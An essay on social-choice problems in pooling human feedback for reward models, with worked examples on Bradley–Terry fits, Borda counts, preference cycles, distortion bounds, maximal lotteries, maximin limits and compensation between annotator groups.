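Suppose that each annotator's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, but that annotators have different utilities. For 60 per cent of them, response A's utility is 2 higher than response B's. For the other 40 per cent, B's is 5 higher.

| | Utility of A minus utility of B | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of annotators | +2 | 0.881 |
| 40% of annotators | −5 | 0.007 |
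| Average | −0.8 | 0.531 |

Average utility favours B by 0.8. But the reward model learns from choices, and annotators choose A 53.1 per cent of the time. The pooled reward that fits these choices puts A ahead by log(0.531 ÷ 0.469), or about 0.125.

The two averages disagree because a chance cannot fall below zero. If the 40 per cent preferred B by 5,000 instead of 5, the pooled chance of choosing A would drop only from 0.531 to 0.528, and A would still win.

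Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the last stage of training can magnify a small lead such as this 0.125. If the old model produced A and B equally often and λ is 0.1, the new one produces A 78 per cent of the time. If λ is 0.02, it produces A 99.8 per cent of the time, and the people who felt most strongly almost never get the response they wanted.

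In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) imagine a company that trains a chatbot to advise students on applying to college. Most of its customers come from well-off families and would slightly rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. A few customers need that information to work out whether they can afford college. Most of the feedback goes against mentioning the grant, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

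Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, assume that utility is a weighted sum of a response's features and that the differences between compared responses follow a bell curve. They show that the pooled reward then ranks responses by a weighted average of people's utilities. Each person's weight is the variance of their choices, averaged over pairs of responses, so people who nearly always know which response they want get the least weight. On this formula, doubling an already strong preference roughly halves its weight, so a person's influence levels off as their preferences get stronger but doesn't disappear. Aouad and colleagues therefore go too far when they say that in the limit this method ignores the people who care most strongly.

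### Noise as the unit

So far the example has taken for granted that a utility of 2 for one person and a utility of 5 for another are in the same unit. Suppose instead that the 40 per cent prefer B by only 1, in the units in which the 60 per cent prefer A by 2, but that their choices are five times less noisy. With the size of a person's noise written as s, the formula becomes

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u(A) − u(B)) / s))

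The value of s is 1 for the 60 per cent and 0.2 for the 40 per cent. For the 40 per cent, −1 divided by 0.2 is −5, so they still choose A 0.7 per cent of the time. Their other choices also stay the same if their other utilities shrink in proportion. But average utility is now 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = +0.8, which favours A.

A developer can't distinguish these two populations using choice data, however much they collect. With a long record of each annotator's choices, they could recover the 2 and the 5, but each number would be in units of that annotator's noise. To average the numbers, the developer has to assume that one person's noise is comparable with another's.

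Researchers usually make this assumption in passing. In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) divide utility by the size of the noise in their choice formula, then set that size to 1 for every annotator "for simplicity". Aouad and colleagues also give everyone noise of the same size. They justify averaging utilities by Harsanyi's theorem, but the theorem doesn't determine how much weight each person's utility gets, and assuming a common noise level is one way of choosing those weights.

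Edgeworth made much the same choice when he took the smallest noticeable increase in pleasure as his unit. A lead of 1 is the gap at which a person picks the better response 73 per cent of the time, so it too is based on what people can tell apart, and it gives more influence to people who notice finer differences. Jevons's objection also applies, because if one annotator feels everything a thousand times as strongly as another and is subject to a thousand times as much noise, both make the same choices.

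We have ordinary reasons to expect some annotators' choices to be noisier than others'. Someone who skims both responses at the end of a long shift will choose A about half the time, even if the difference matters a great deal to them. So will a careful reader who hardly cares about the difference. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that choice probabilities alone cannot separate how much someone values a response from how attentive they are, or from a habit of picking a default option. A developer could check attention separately, for instance with questions that have known answers, but that would show how carefully annotators read, not how much they have at stake.

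Even if everyone's noise were the same size, pooled choices would not determine average utility. Annotators would also choose A 53.1 per cent of the time if every one of them preferred it by 0.125, and average utility would then favour A. The general reason, according to Halpern and colleagues, is that the chance of choosing a response does not rise in a straight line with its lead in utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, even when annotators make no errors, no method can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons that don't record who made them. Tracking individual annotators would reduce this second problem but not the problem of the unit.

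### When majorities track averages

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a reward model trained on pooled choices can still rank responses by average utility. It does so if people's departures from the average are independent across responses and have the same distribution for each, and a mild technical condition is met. Random differences in taste fit this assumption, but the Pell Grant example doesn't, because people differ far more in how much they value information on grants than in how much they value most of what a chatbot might tell them.

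Aouad and colleagues instead assume that preferences are symmetric, so that for every person who likes a response more than average by some amount, somebody else likes it less than average by the same amount. Under this assumption, the majority always prefers the response with the higher average utility. Their sign estimator therefore chooses scores whose order agrees with as many of the annotators' choices as possible, ignoring how far one score exceeds another. They tested it on simulated people modelled on real ones, without making the simulated preferences symmetric. The standard fit ranked 12 per cent of pairs of responses against the average preference, compared with 8 per cent for the sign estimator. The sign estimator also reduced the angle between the fitted direction of preference and the true average from 63 to 41 degrees.

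That is a real improvement for a small change in the training procedure. But the symmetry assumption rules out the hardest cases. In the 60/40 example, 53 per cent of choices favour A, so the sign estimator also picks A. The assumption fails there because nobody prefers A strongly enough to balance the people who strongly prefer B.

### Counting wins

With more than two responses, the pooled reward depends on which responses annotators compare. Siththaranjan and colleagues were the first to show for RLHF that the pooled reward ranks responses by Borda count, the average chance that an annotator prefers a response to another one. This result assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn at random, and a reward model that can give each response any score. Arrow's club election, in which members gave 4 points to their first choice and 1 to their last, also used the Borda count.

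If the model predicted that a response would win less often than it actually does, raising that response's score would improve the fit. At the best fit, each response's predicted average win rate therefore equals its actual one. A response with a higher score has a higher predicted win rate against the same opponents, so scores and win rates rank the responses in the same order. Halpern and colleagues trace the main step of this proof to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

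For an annotator who chooses without noise, a Borda count replaces the utility of each response with the share of other responses it beats. Everyone's scale then has the same steps, however much they care. Like the equal-range rule, this gives people equal influence, but it also discards how strongly each person prefers one response to the next.

Suppose annotators now choose without noise, and 60 per cent prefer A to B while 40 per cent prefer B to A. With only these two responses, A's pooled reward is 0.41 higher than B's. Then someone adds response C, a clumsier paraphrase of B that everyone likes a little less. The 60 per cent rank the responses A, B, C, and the 40 per cent rank them B, C, A.

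| Response | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B now leads A by 0.31, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B and nobody wants C most. Arrow's independence condition forbids this dependence on other options. The dependence matters more for language models than for elections because, as Halpern and colleagues point out, models readily produce many versions of the same answer. The number of versions depends as much on how the developer sampled the responses as on what people want.

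The 60 per cent could return A to first place by claiming to prefer C to B, which would lower B's average to 40 per cent, below A's 60. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that this gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences, much as people who expect compensation have a reason to exaggerate their losses.

The ranking also depends on how often the developer shows annotators each pair. The figures above assume that they see all three pairs equally often. If they see A against B more than twice as often as each of the other pairs, A regains the lead, even though the annotators and their preferences are the same.

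Siththaranjan and colleagues studied the effect of pooling in a public dataset where annotators judged half of the response pairs by which response was more helpful and the other half by which was less harmful. They tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. A model trained only on the helpfulness half scored the harmful answer above a safe one 52.4 per cent of the time, compared with 3.7 per cent for a model trained only on the harmlessness half and 25.1 per cent for a model trained on both. The last figure came from mixing two standards in the proportions the dataset happened to contain, and nobody had decided that harmful answers should win a quarter of the time.

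### One score cannot cycle

Like a social welfare function, a reward model gives each option one number, so it cannot produce the reversals and cycles of the compensation tests. But people's pooled choices can still form a cycle. In Arrow's example, disarmament beats cold war, cold war beats hot war and hot war beats disarmament, each by two votes to one. Dong and colleagues use a cycle with the same proportions to explain what happens when one tries to fit a score to it.

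To match a two-thirds majority, the winning response needs a score lead of log 2, or about 0.69, so the three leads around the loop would have to add up to 2.08. But the differences between scores always add up to zero around a loop, because it ends at the score where it began. According to *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, a score can reproduce the observed chances exactly if and only if the log-odds add up to zero around every loop of comparisons.

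When preferences form a cycle, the fitted scores again depend on how often annotators compare each pair. If annotators see all three pairs equally often, disarmament, cold war and hot war all get the same score, and the reward model predicts an even split on every pair. A reader of the scores would conclude that people don't mind which they get. If annotators never compare disarmament with hot war, disarmament comes first, cold war second and hot war third. The model then predicts that 80 per cent of people would choose disarmament over hot war, when only a third would. If the missing comparison is instead disarmament with cold war, cold war comes first, and if it is cold war with hot war, hot war comes first.

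A developer who decides which pairs to collect therefore has the same power as a committee chair under the double test, where the order of the comparisons determines the winner. The committee could discover the cycle by making one more comparison, but a reward model's scores look equally consistent whichever pair is missing. Only someone who checks the scores against the original choices can see that they fit badly.

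Dong and colleagues split the error in a reward model's fit into two parts. The model works from a numerical summary of each response, and the first part arises when that summary fails to distinguish responses that people distinguish. The second arises because no single score can match the pooled choices. A more detailed summary reduces the first part but can increase the second, because it reveals disagreements that a cruder summary averages away. In their experiments, including some on people's ratings of jokes and preferences for sushi, the total error was often lowest with a summary of intermediate detail.

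If the last stage of the reward model is flexible enough, knowing more about the responses cannot make the best possible score worse, because any score computed from a crude summary can also be computed from a more detailed one that contains it. The extra error in the experiments must therefore come from limits on the scores or on how well training can find them. The division is still useful, since a developer who sees a poor fit might otherwise build a larger reward model, which cannot remove a cycle.

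### How much can the average lose?

Even if no method can always find the response with the highest average utility, we can measure how far short a method might fall. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) do this by defining a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any model could have achieved to the average utility of the model the method produces. A perfect method would have a distortion of 1.

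They assume that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that a person chooses one response over another with a probability given by the logistic function of β times the difference in utility. Everyone has the same β, and a higher β makes choices less noisy. If people would choose the worst possible response over the best in 1 per cent of cases, β is about 4.6.

Some loss is unavoidable. Suppose that one response in a long list has a utility of 1 for 2.3 per cent of people and 0 for everyone else. Every other response has a utility of 0 for those 2.3 per cent and 0.01 for everyone else. People as a whole then choose each response half the time in every pairing, so nobody can tell from the data which response has the highest average utility, even though its average is about 2.34 times that of any other. Gölz and colleagues prove that, at this β, no method that gets one comparison from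 each person can guarantee a distortion below 2.34, however many people take part.

Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a model to win at least half of pairwise choices against any rival, achieves this best possible guarantee. RLHF does worse. Without a penalty for changing the model, its distortion is above 2.34 and at most the square of that, about 5.5. With the penalty, its distortion can grow exponentially with β, and under some ways of choosing pairs it has no limit. DPO is equivalent to RLHF in this analysis, so the same results apply to it.

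The penalty does so much damage because annotators may spend most of their time on responses that the model will hardly ever produce. Take three responses, D, E and F, with these utilities:

| Response | 90% of people | 10% of people | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.2 | 0 | 0.18 |
| E | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| F | 1 | 0 | 0.90 |

Suppose that F makes up nine-tenths of the responses used in the comparisons, perhaps because those responses come from a better model, while the model in training almost never produces F. People prefer D to E 64 per cent of the time. But most of the evidence about D and E comes from comparisons with F, and E beats F 11 per cent of the time while D beats it 7 per cent of the time. E therefore gets a higher score than D. F has the highest score, but the penalty keeps it rare, so training shifts the model from D to E and lowers average utility.

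These are worst cases, and Gölz and colleagues have not established how badly RLHF can do with the penalty when annotators compare responses sampled from the model itself. They also note that the Chatbot Arena leaderboard ranks language models with the same Bradley–Terry fit and deliberately collects more comparisons for new and highly ranked models. Its rankings may therefore depend on which models it pairs as well as on what users want.

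Distortion also depends on the assumption that made the 60/40 example ambiguous. A ratio of average utilities is meaningful only if people's utilities are comparable, and here a common β makes them comparable. Anyone who rejects that assumption has no reason to accept the figure of 2.34, but also cannot defend RLHF by saying that it maximises average utility, since it fails to do so even when the assumption holds.

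### Overruling everybody

Even the Kaldor test approves every Pareto improvement. A reward model should likewise give a higher score to a response that every annotator prefers. It does if each response's score can be set independently, because the scores then rank responses by Borda count, which is higher for the preferred response. But real reward models have to score responses that no annotator has seen, so they calculate scores from features of the response. Changing one score then changes others, and the response that every annotator prefers may not get the higher score.

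*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies reward models that multiply each feature by a fixed weight and add up the results. It proves that even with the best-fitting weights, such a model can give the response everyone prefers a lower score than the alternative. This holds for Bradley–Terry fitting and for a wide class of similar methods. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) identifies an incorrect value in the proof but confirms that the theorem still holds with the correct value.

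A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose the score is p × length + q × accuracy. All annotators want accuracy. Two-thirds of them also like long responses and one-third dislike them, and everyone cares as much about a unit of length as about a unit of accuracy. Annotators always choose the response they like better, and they see these three pairs equally often:

| The first response, compared with the second | Share choosing the first | Lead that would match this share |
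|---|---|---|
| 1 unit longer, equally accurate | Two-thirds | 0.69 |
| 3 units longer, 1 unit more accurate | Two-thirds | 0.69 |
| Equally long, 0.05 units more accurate | Everyone | As large as possible |

The best fit has p = 0.37 and q = −0.30, so the reward model penalizes accuracy even though every annotator wants it. The longer response gets two-thirds of the choices whether it is 1 unit longer or 3. To give it about the same lead in both cases, the model has to offset the extra length, and it can do so only by penalizing accuracy. The third pair favors a positive q, but its responses differ too little in accuracy to have much effect. So q stays negative, and the less accurate response in that pair scores higher, though every annotator rejected it.

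Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, compare this to a limited budget. Disagreement penalises large leads in either direction, so the fit can't satisfy every comparison by enlarging every lead. The budget goes to differences that are large or common, and a small difference on which everyone agrees may get none of it.

Hollender and Kraiczy also considered a more flexible reward model as a remedy. They proved that the problem can still arise if the score is a polynomial of any fixed degree or comes from a simple neural network of any fixed width above one, with suitable limits on its parameters. In the polynomial case, their counterexample needs more responses as the degree rises. A flexible enough model can therefore avoid the problem on any given set of responses, but no fixed degree avoids it on every set. They could guarantee unanimity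 for models that add up weighted features, but under idealised conditions. The compared responses must differ in every direction equally often and always by the same amount, whereas in the example the differences in length were far larger than the differences in accuracy.

These proofs show that such cases can occur, but not how often. Hollender and Kraiczy acknowledge that large groups of annotators seldom agree unanimously. Nasipuri and colleagues studied real preference data with each annotator's choices recorded. They designed a scoring method to respect unanimous and majority preferences, and its scores went against those preferences about 16 per cent less often than scores from a Bradley–Terry fit. So the standard fit does go against annotators' shared preferences in practice, although that figure combines violations of unanimous preferences with violations of majority ones.

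Hollender and Kraiczy are more concerned about a different use of the same method, in which the voters are a few written principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Three principles will agree on which of two responses is better much more often than thousands of people will. If the reward model scores the other response higher when they agree, it trains the language model towards a response that is worse by every standard its developer wrote down.

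## Which ways of pooling feedback avoid a hidden comparison, and what do they cost?

A pooled reward weighs annotators' preferences against each other, using weights that nobody chose. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that if the annotators are an unrepresentative group of contractors, the model also does not follow society's preferences. A developer can instead treat disagreement as error, use only the order of each person's preferences, choose the weights openly, train different models for different people, or compensate those who lose.

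### Treating disagreement as error

Annotators' interests do not conflict if they are all trying to answer the same factual question. In that case, Hicks's thermometers all measure the same temperature. For example, if a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of medicine and an annotator marks it as correct, the annotator has made a mistake, and the developer can overrule them without weighing anyone's loss.

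Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, calls this the evidence model and contrasts it with two others. In the extension model, annotators try to judge as the developer would. OpenAI took this approach with InstructGPT, an early language model trained on human feedback, and tended to reject applicants for annotation work who agreed with its researchers less than 75 per cent of the time. In the authority model, annotators act as a small legislature, and their verdict counts because they represent the public. The extension model avoids comparing annotators only because no preferences count except the developer's, which makes the developer a dictator in Arrow's sense.

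Majority voting works well when there is a fact to find. If each of 101 annotators independently has a 60 per cent chance of being right, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time. But if a common misconception lowers everyone's chance to 40 per cent, the majority is wrong about 98 per cent of the time.

Coyne argues that the evidence model does not suit questions that reasonable people persistently disagree about and no standard settles. Developers can still use it to find out what a community thinks, for instance whether people find a song lyric offensive. But suppose the annotators show that 60 per cent of people find the lyric mildly amusing and 40 per cent find it deeply insulting. The developer has good evidence about both groups but still has to weigh one against the other.

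Even on questions of value, some disagreement is plainly error. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, ask whether annotators' answers record preferences at all. In PRISM, a dataset of scores out of 100, they found 683 cases where the same person scored two nearly identical exchanges. In a fifth of these, the scores differed by at least 15 points. One annotator gave the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, where annotators rate how harmful prompts are, another gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version of it.

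Such errors seem to skew in one direction, and averaging removes only random errors. The less consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators rated prompts about 13 points less harmful than the more consistent half did. Removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts.

The remaining annotators are not necessarily nearer the truth. The scale stops at 100, so someone who scores almost every prompt near the top has little room to be inconsistent. That alone could produce part of the link between consistency and severity. If so, a developer who removes inconsistent annotators is partly removing lenient ones. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

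A developer can also make the opposite mistake and discard a real difference as error. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Malaysia's independence date. Some Malaysians say 1957, when Malaya became independent, and others say 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia. A developer cannot tell from the vote shares whether the less popular date is wrong or is right on another reading of the question.

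Chua and colleagues looked for similar cases by asking 20 Malaysians to judge responses to 107 prompts. Three people judged each prompt's three responses and could accept as many as they liked. On 79 per cent of the prompts, a majority accepted more than one response. This is weaker evidence of hidden agreement than it looks, because participants accepted 65 per cent of all responses, and if they had accepted that share at random, a majority would still have accepted more than one response on about 80 per cent of the prompts. A reward model can also give two acceptable responses equally high scores.

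### Using only the order of preference

Where annotators disagree, the developer can count their choices and ignore how much anyone cares. A pooled reward already does something close to this, since under ideal conditions it ranks responses by Borda count. Halpern and colleagues add that many developers first replace the annotators' choices on each pair with the majority's choice. The reward then follows Copeland's rule instead, ranking responses by how many others they beat in a majority vote. Both rules produce a ranking, so they have to break any cycle in people's choices.

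A maximal lottery assigns probabilities to the options instead of ranking them. Suppose 55 per cent of annotators prefer A to B, 60 per cent prefer B to C and 65 per cent prefer C to A. The maximal lottery produces A a third of the time, B half the time and C a sixth of the time. Against a rival that always produces A, it loses by 10 percentage points when it produces B and wins by 30 when it produces C. Half of 10 equals a sixth of 30, so it breaks even. It also breaks even against B, C and any mixture of the three.

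If one response beats every other by a majority, the lottery always produces that response. It therefore avoids the earlier problem, in which adding a clumsy paraphrase of B lifted B above A, because A beats both B and the paraphrase by 60 to 40. Halpern and colleagues note that exact copies never affect a maximal lottery, but a near-copy can, however close it is.

They also describe a way to fix the pooled reward by giving a response less weight the more near-duplicates it has. The proof that this works assumes that annotators' choices change gradually as a response changes, so it does not cover a paraphrase that is almost identical to the original but everyone likes slightly less.

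Nash learning from human feedback applies the same idea to language models, which have too many possible responses to list. The developer trains one model to predict which of two responses an annotator would choose, without giving either a score. Training then raises the chance that people would choose the language model's response over one from another version of itself. Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning keeps its guarantee on average utility even with a penalty for moving away from the old model, whatever the old model was like. The guarantee is relative to the best model that stays equally close to the old one.

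Maximal lotteries avoid Arrow's result by not ranking the responses. They also need no exchange rate between Ann's units and Ben's, because they use only which response is chosen each time. They still settle conflicts between people by counting each choice as one vote, however much is at stake. In the 60/40 example, the 60 per cent who prefer A by 2 outvote the 40 per cent who prefer B by 5, so Nash learning without the penalty produces A every time.

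A gentler rule picks an annotator at random for each question and follows that person's preference. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) prove in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences under this rule. The same is true of any rule that takes a separate vote on each question, as long as an extra vote for an option never counts against it.

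They also find that ordinary RLHF is close to this rule. Suppose a model chooses between two responses with the probabilities that its pooled reward predicts, and is given the same mix of questions as in training. On their assumptions about utility, everyone then does exactly as well on average as if a random annotator had made each choice, with the mistakes annotators usually make. In the 60/40 example, such a model produces A 53 per cent of the time. But developers usually train the language model to seek high scores, which increases A's lead. The pooled reward is also vulnerable to misreporting, since an annotator whose honest choices would be noisy can gain influence by pretending to be certain.

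### Choosing the weights openly

A developer can instead accept that any policy weighs people against each other, and decide how to weigh them. The simplest method is to estimate each person's utilities, assign weights and maximise the weighted sum. Another is to protect whoever does worst. MaxMin-RLHF, which Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024, sorts annotators into types with similar preferences and trains the language model to do as well as possible for the type it serves worst.

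Identifying the worst-off type requires comparing levels of utility, which choices alone do not reveal. Adding 100 to all of one type's scores could change which type counts as worst-off without changing how well the scores fit the choices. Someone therefore has to decide what counts as zero for each type. Wojtowicz and colleagues set zero at the utility a person would get on average if a coin toss decided between the two responses.

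The next table applies this zero to the 60/40 example, assuming the utilities of 2 and 5 are in the same unit. If the model always produces B, each of the 60 per cent loses 1 unit, because a coin toss would have given them their favourite half the time.

| Rule | How often the model produces A | Each of the 60% | Each of the 40% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average utility | Never | −1 | +2.5 | +0.4 |
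| Highest average, but nobody loses more than 0.2 | 40% | −0.2 | +0.5 | +0.08 |
| Maximin | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A random annotator's favourite | 60% | +0.2 | −0.5 | −0.08 |
| Nash learning without the penalty | Always | +1 | −2.5 | −0.4 |

Following a random annotator does worse on average here than tossing a coin. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that this rule can achieve an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible average. This happens when a few people strongly prefer one option and most people weakly prefer the other.

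The limit on losses in the second row works by changing the weights. If everyone counts equally, the preference for A has a total strength of 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 and the preference for B has 0.4 × 5 = 2. The limit raises the weight on the 60 per cent from 0.6 to 1, so both sides come to 2 and the model can mix the two responses. A developer who sets a limit on harm therefore also sets an exchange rate between the two groups' preferences, but learns the rate only after solving the problem.

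### Alignment as linear optimisation

With thousands of prompts, it is hard to work out which model satisfies such a limit, because people's gains do not rise in proportion to the numbers that developers adjust in training. Wojtowicz and colleagues avoid this problem by describing each response with a list of numerical features and assuming that each person's utility is a weighted sum of them. They then calculate the model's impact, which lists how much more of each feature the model delivers than coin tosses would.

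Suppose half of a model's choices are between responses that differ only by 2 units of length, and the other half are between responses that differ only by 2 units of accuracy. The model always picks the longer response, and it picks the more accurate one 75 per cent of the time. Its impact is

length: ½ × 2 × (1 − ½) = 0.5

accuracy: ½ × 2 × (0.75 − ½) = 0.25

A person who values a unit of accuracy at 4 and a unit of length at −1 gains 4 × 0.25 − 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 from this model.

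Everybody's gain is now a weighted sum of the same few numbers. In the example, the possible impacts form a square, because each feature can take any value from −0.5 to 0.5. In general, they form a convex shape with flat sides, so any mixture of two possible impacts is also possible. Finding the impact with the highest weighted utility is then a linear programme, which computers solve routinely, and a limit on harm to a person or group only removes part of the shape. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that every impact inside the shape corresponds to exactly one setting of the scoring model, so the developer can choose the impact first and then work back to the model.

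Some limits on harm do not require comparing utilities between people. Tripling Ben's utilities does not change whether he does worse than with a coin toss, or whether he loses more than 5 per cent of the most he could gain. Maximin and the weighted sum that the developer maximises within the limits both require a comparison. Wojtowicz and colleagues justify the sum by Harsanyi's theorem, which does not determine the weights. They estimate each person's utilities from that person's own choices, so the noise in those choices is again the unit of utility.

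They applied the method to four sets of real choices by participants: which of two patients should get a kidney, who should receive donated food, which model response was better, and which of two groups to save in a trolley case. The table shows how much average utility people would lose if a random participant's preference decided each case, as a share of the most they could gain over a coin toss. The majority's lead is the average gap between the shares on the larger and smaller sides. The last column shows how often the fitted preferences predicted choices the researchers had held back.

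| Choices about | Share of the possible gain lost | Majority's average lead | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 15.7% | 66 points | 87.8% |
| Model responses | 26.0% | 60 points | 74.5% |
| Food distribution | 31.0% | 52 points | 79.5% |
| Trolley cases | 41.8% | 41 points | 60.1% |

The loss is larger where people are more evenly divided. None of the losses comes near the worst case, so the loss from random choice may be acceptable in return for honest answers when most people agree. The trolley figure is the least reliable. The fitted preferences predicted only 60 per cent of choices correctly, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and errors in estimating preferences can make people seem to disagree more than they do. The food data come from only 19 people.

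For the model responses, which had 2,387 annotators, Wojtowicz and colleagues also tested limits on harm. The highest-average model, RLHF and the random-annotator rule each left some people worse off than a coin toss would have. The limits prevented this, but stricter limits lowered average utility. Most of that loss came from accommodating a few people, and leaving one of them out of the data made everybody else better off. Samuelson's criterion had a similar weakness, since one person with unusual tastes could stop it from approving a reform.

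The guarantees also cover only what the features describe. Wojtowicz and colleagues summarised each model response with 15 features, so a response that hurts someone in a way these features miss does not count as harming that person. They also tried adding squared terms, in case people's utilities were not weighted sums of the features. This improved predictions on every measure only for the kidney choices, and ignoring the squared terms lowered average utility by at most 4 per cent in any of the four sets.

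Rules that protect the worst-off, such as maximin, also require data that developers often don't collect. Suppose one response gives everyone a utility of 2, while another gives half of the people 3 and the other half 1. The averages are equal, but maximin favours the first response. Halpern and colleagues report that one comparison from each annotator is not enough to apply such a rule, because a population of indifferent people and a population evenly split between opposite strong preferences would both choose each response half the time. Under suitable conditions, two comparisons from each person are enough to work out the mix of preferences, if the developer records which answers came from the same person.

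### Different models for different people

If the 60 per cent get A and the 40 per cent get B, nobody has to lose. The average gain, in the units of the earlier table, is 1.6, four times the best that one model can achieve for everyone. No exchange rate is needed, because each person's responses depend only on that person's preferences.

Few users make enough choices to train a separate reward model from scratch. Halpern and colleagues describe methods that learn a few components from everyone's data and then estimate, from a handful of a user's choices, how much weight that user puts on each. One component might be brevity and another caution. Other methods sort annotators into groups, by demographics or by their choices, and fit a reward model to each group. The members of a group may still disagree, in which case fitting one model to them involves the same hidden comparison within the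 group.

A handful of choices is also a weak basis for a personal model if people are as inconsistent as Ghafouri and colleagues found. The annotator who scored one greeting 10, 50 and 100 would get a different model depending on which day the developer asked. Two annotators may disagree only because one reads "helpful" as "informative" and the other reads it as "comforting". In that case, rewording the question would be better than training a separate model for each.

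Even accurate personalisation can harm users by reinforcing their views and narrowing what they read, and Halpern and colleagues note that some researchers want to limit it for this reason. Coyne gives the example of whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer, and would put that question to representative annotators. A chatbot trained on each user's preferences instead might name different winners to different people.

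Other decisions have to be shared because they affect people outside the conversation. When participants disagree about who should get a kidney, only one patient can receive it. A user who wants help with harassing a neighbour may like the answer, but a reward model trained on that user's choices leaves out the neighbour. Developers also have to choose how a model treats new users whose preferences are still unknown, what the common components are, and how much effort to spend on needs that few people have.

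A company can therefore personalise every answer and still weight its customers differently. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) allows for this in one version of its model of competing AI providers, where each provider's utility is roughly a weighted sum of its users' utilities.

### Compensating the people who lose

Kaldor would have asked whether the people who gain from a model could compensate those who lose. A limited search found no paper that applies his test to annotators, so this argument is inferred from the test's definition.

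The test requires something that the gainers could give up and the losers would want, and money is the obvious candidate. A would then pass if the people who prefer it would pay more for it than the people who prefer B would need to be paid to accept it. But richer people's preferences would count for more, as in the factory smoke example. Paying annotators would also often compensate the wrong people, since the annotators may not be the ones who use the model.

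*Stabilizing Welfare-Maximizing Decisions via Endogenous Transfers* (2026) studies compensation agreed before a vote. Agents can sign contracts that share out the gains if a particular option wins. When each agent can veto a bad outcome, there is always a stable set of contracts that leads to the option with the highest total utility. The proof assumes that agents can transfer utility to each other, which already supplies a common unit.

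Gains on other prompts are a more natural form of compensation. Suppose the two groups also disagree about a second prompt, which comes up as often as the first. The 60 per cent prefer response C to response D by 4, and the 40 per cent prefer D to C by 1. The table shows each group's total gain across the two prompts, compared with choosing the responses by coin toss.

| Responses to the two prompts | Each of the 60% | Each of the 40% |
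|---|---|---|
| A and D | −1 | −2 |
| A and C | +3 | −3 |
| B and D | −3 | +3 |
| B and C | +1 | +2 |

If a model produces A and D, each group gets its favourite on the prompt it cares less about. Switching to B and C makes everyone better off, because each group loses less on one prompt than it gains on the other. Tripling one group's utilities would not change this. A pooled reward that scores each prompt separately could miss this improvement, since a majority may prefer A on the first prompt and nobody asks what they would accept in exchange.

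Finding such an exchange is useful, but the Kaldor test adds little to it. If redistribution includes switching to any response on any prompt, then every model can be "redistributed" into every other. In the earlier notation, R(x) and R(y) are the same set, F, which contains all the feasible models. The test then becomes:

a move from x to y passes if F contains a Pareto improvement on x.

This condition does not depend on y. If x is wasteful, any move from it passes, including the move from A and D to A and C, which leaves the 40 per cent worse off. If x is efficient, no move from it passes. So the test can't rank A and C against B and D, or either of them against B and C. The Hicks test does not help, because every move to an efficient model passes it. Neither test could settle Pigou's transfer from rich to poor, for the same reason, and the double test doesn't help here either.

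If the developer tried to rescue the Kaldor test by allowing compensation on only some prompts, the result would depend on where they drew the line between changing the policy and compensating for it, and the annotators' preferences don't determine where that line should be. Suppose the developer asks whether the 60 per cent could compensate the 40 per cent for a change from B to A using only the second prompt. Each of the 40 per cent would lose 5 from the change and regain at most 1 from concessions on that prompt, so the change fails the test. It might pass if more prompts could be used for compensation.

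Actual compensation avoids this difficulty. With Wojtowicz and colleagues' method, a developer can require that nobody do worse, over all prompts together, than under a chosen reference model. If the reference is the model already in use, and the estimates of people's preferences are right, any replacement that meets the requirement and benefits someone is a Pareto improvement. Wojtowicz and colleagues also describe a looser version, in which people accept a loss if the average gain is large enough relative to it, but this again involves weighing one person's loss against other people's gains.

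The strict version can check whether a new model is acceptable without such weighing, though choosing among several acceptable models still requires it. Its main drawback is the one Scitovsky identified in objecting to approving reforms only with compensation. If the current model always produces A and C, the 40 per cent are at −3, and every other option in the table would make the 60 per cent worse off, so the developer would have to leave the model as it is, however badly it serves the 40 per cent.
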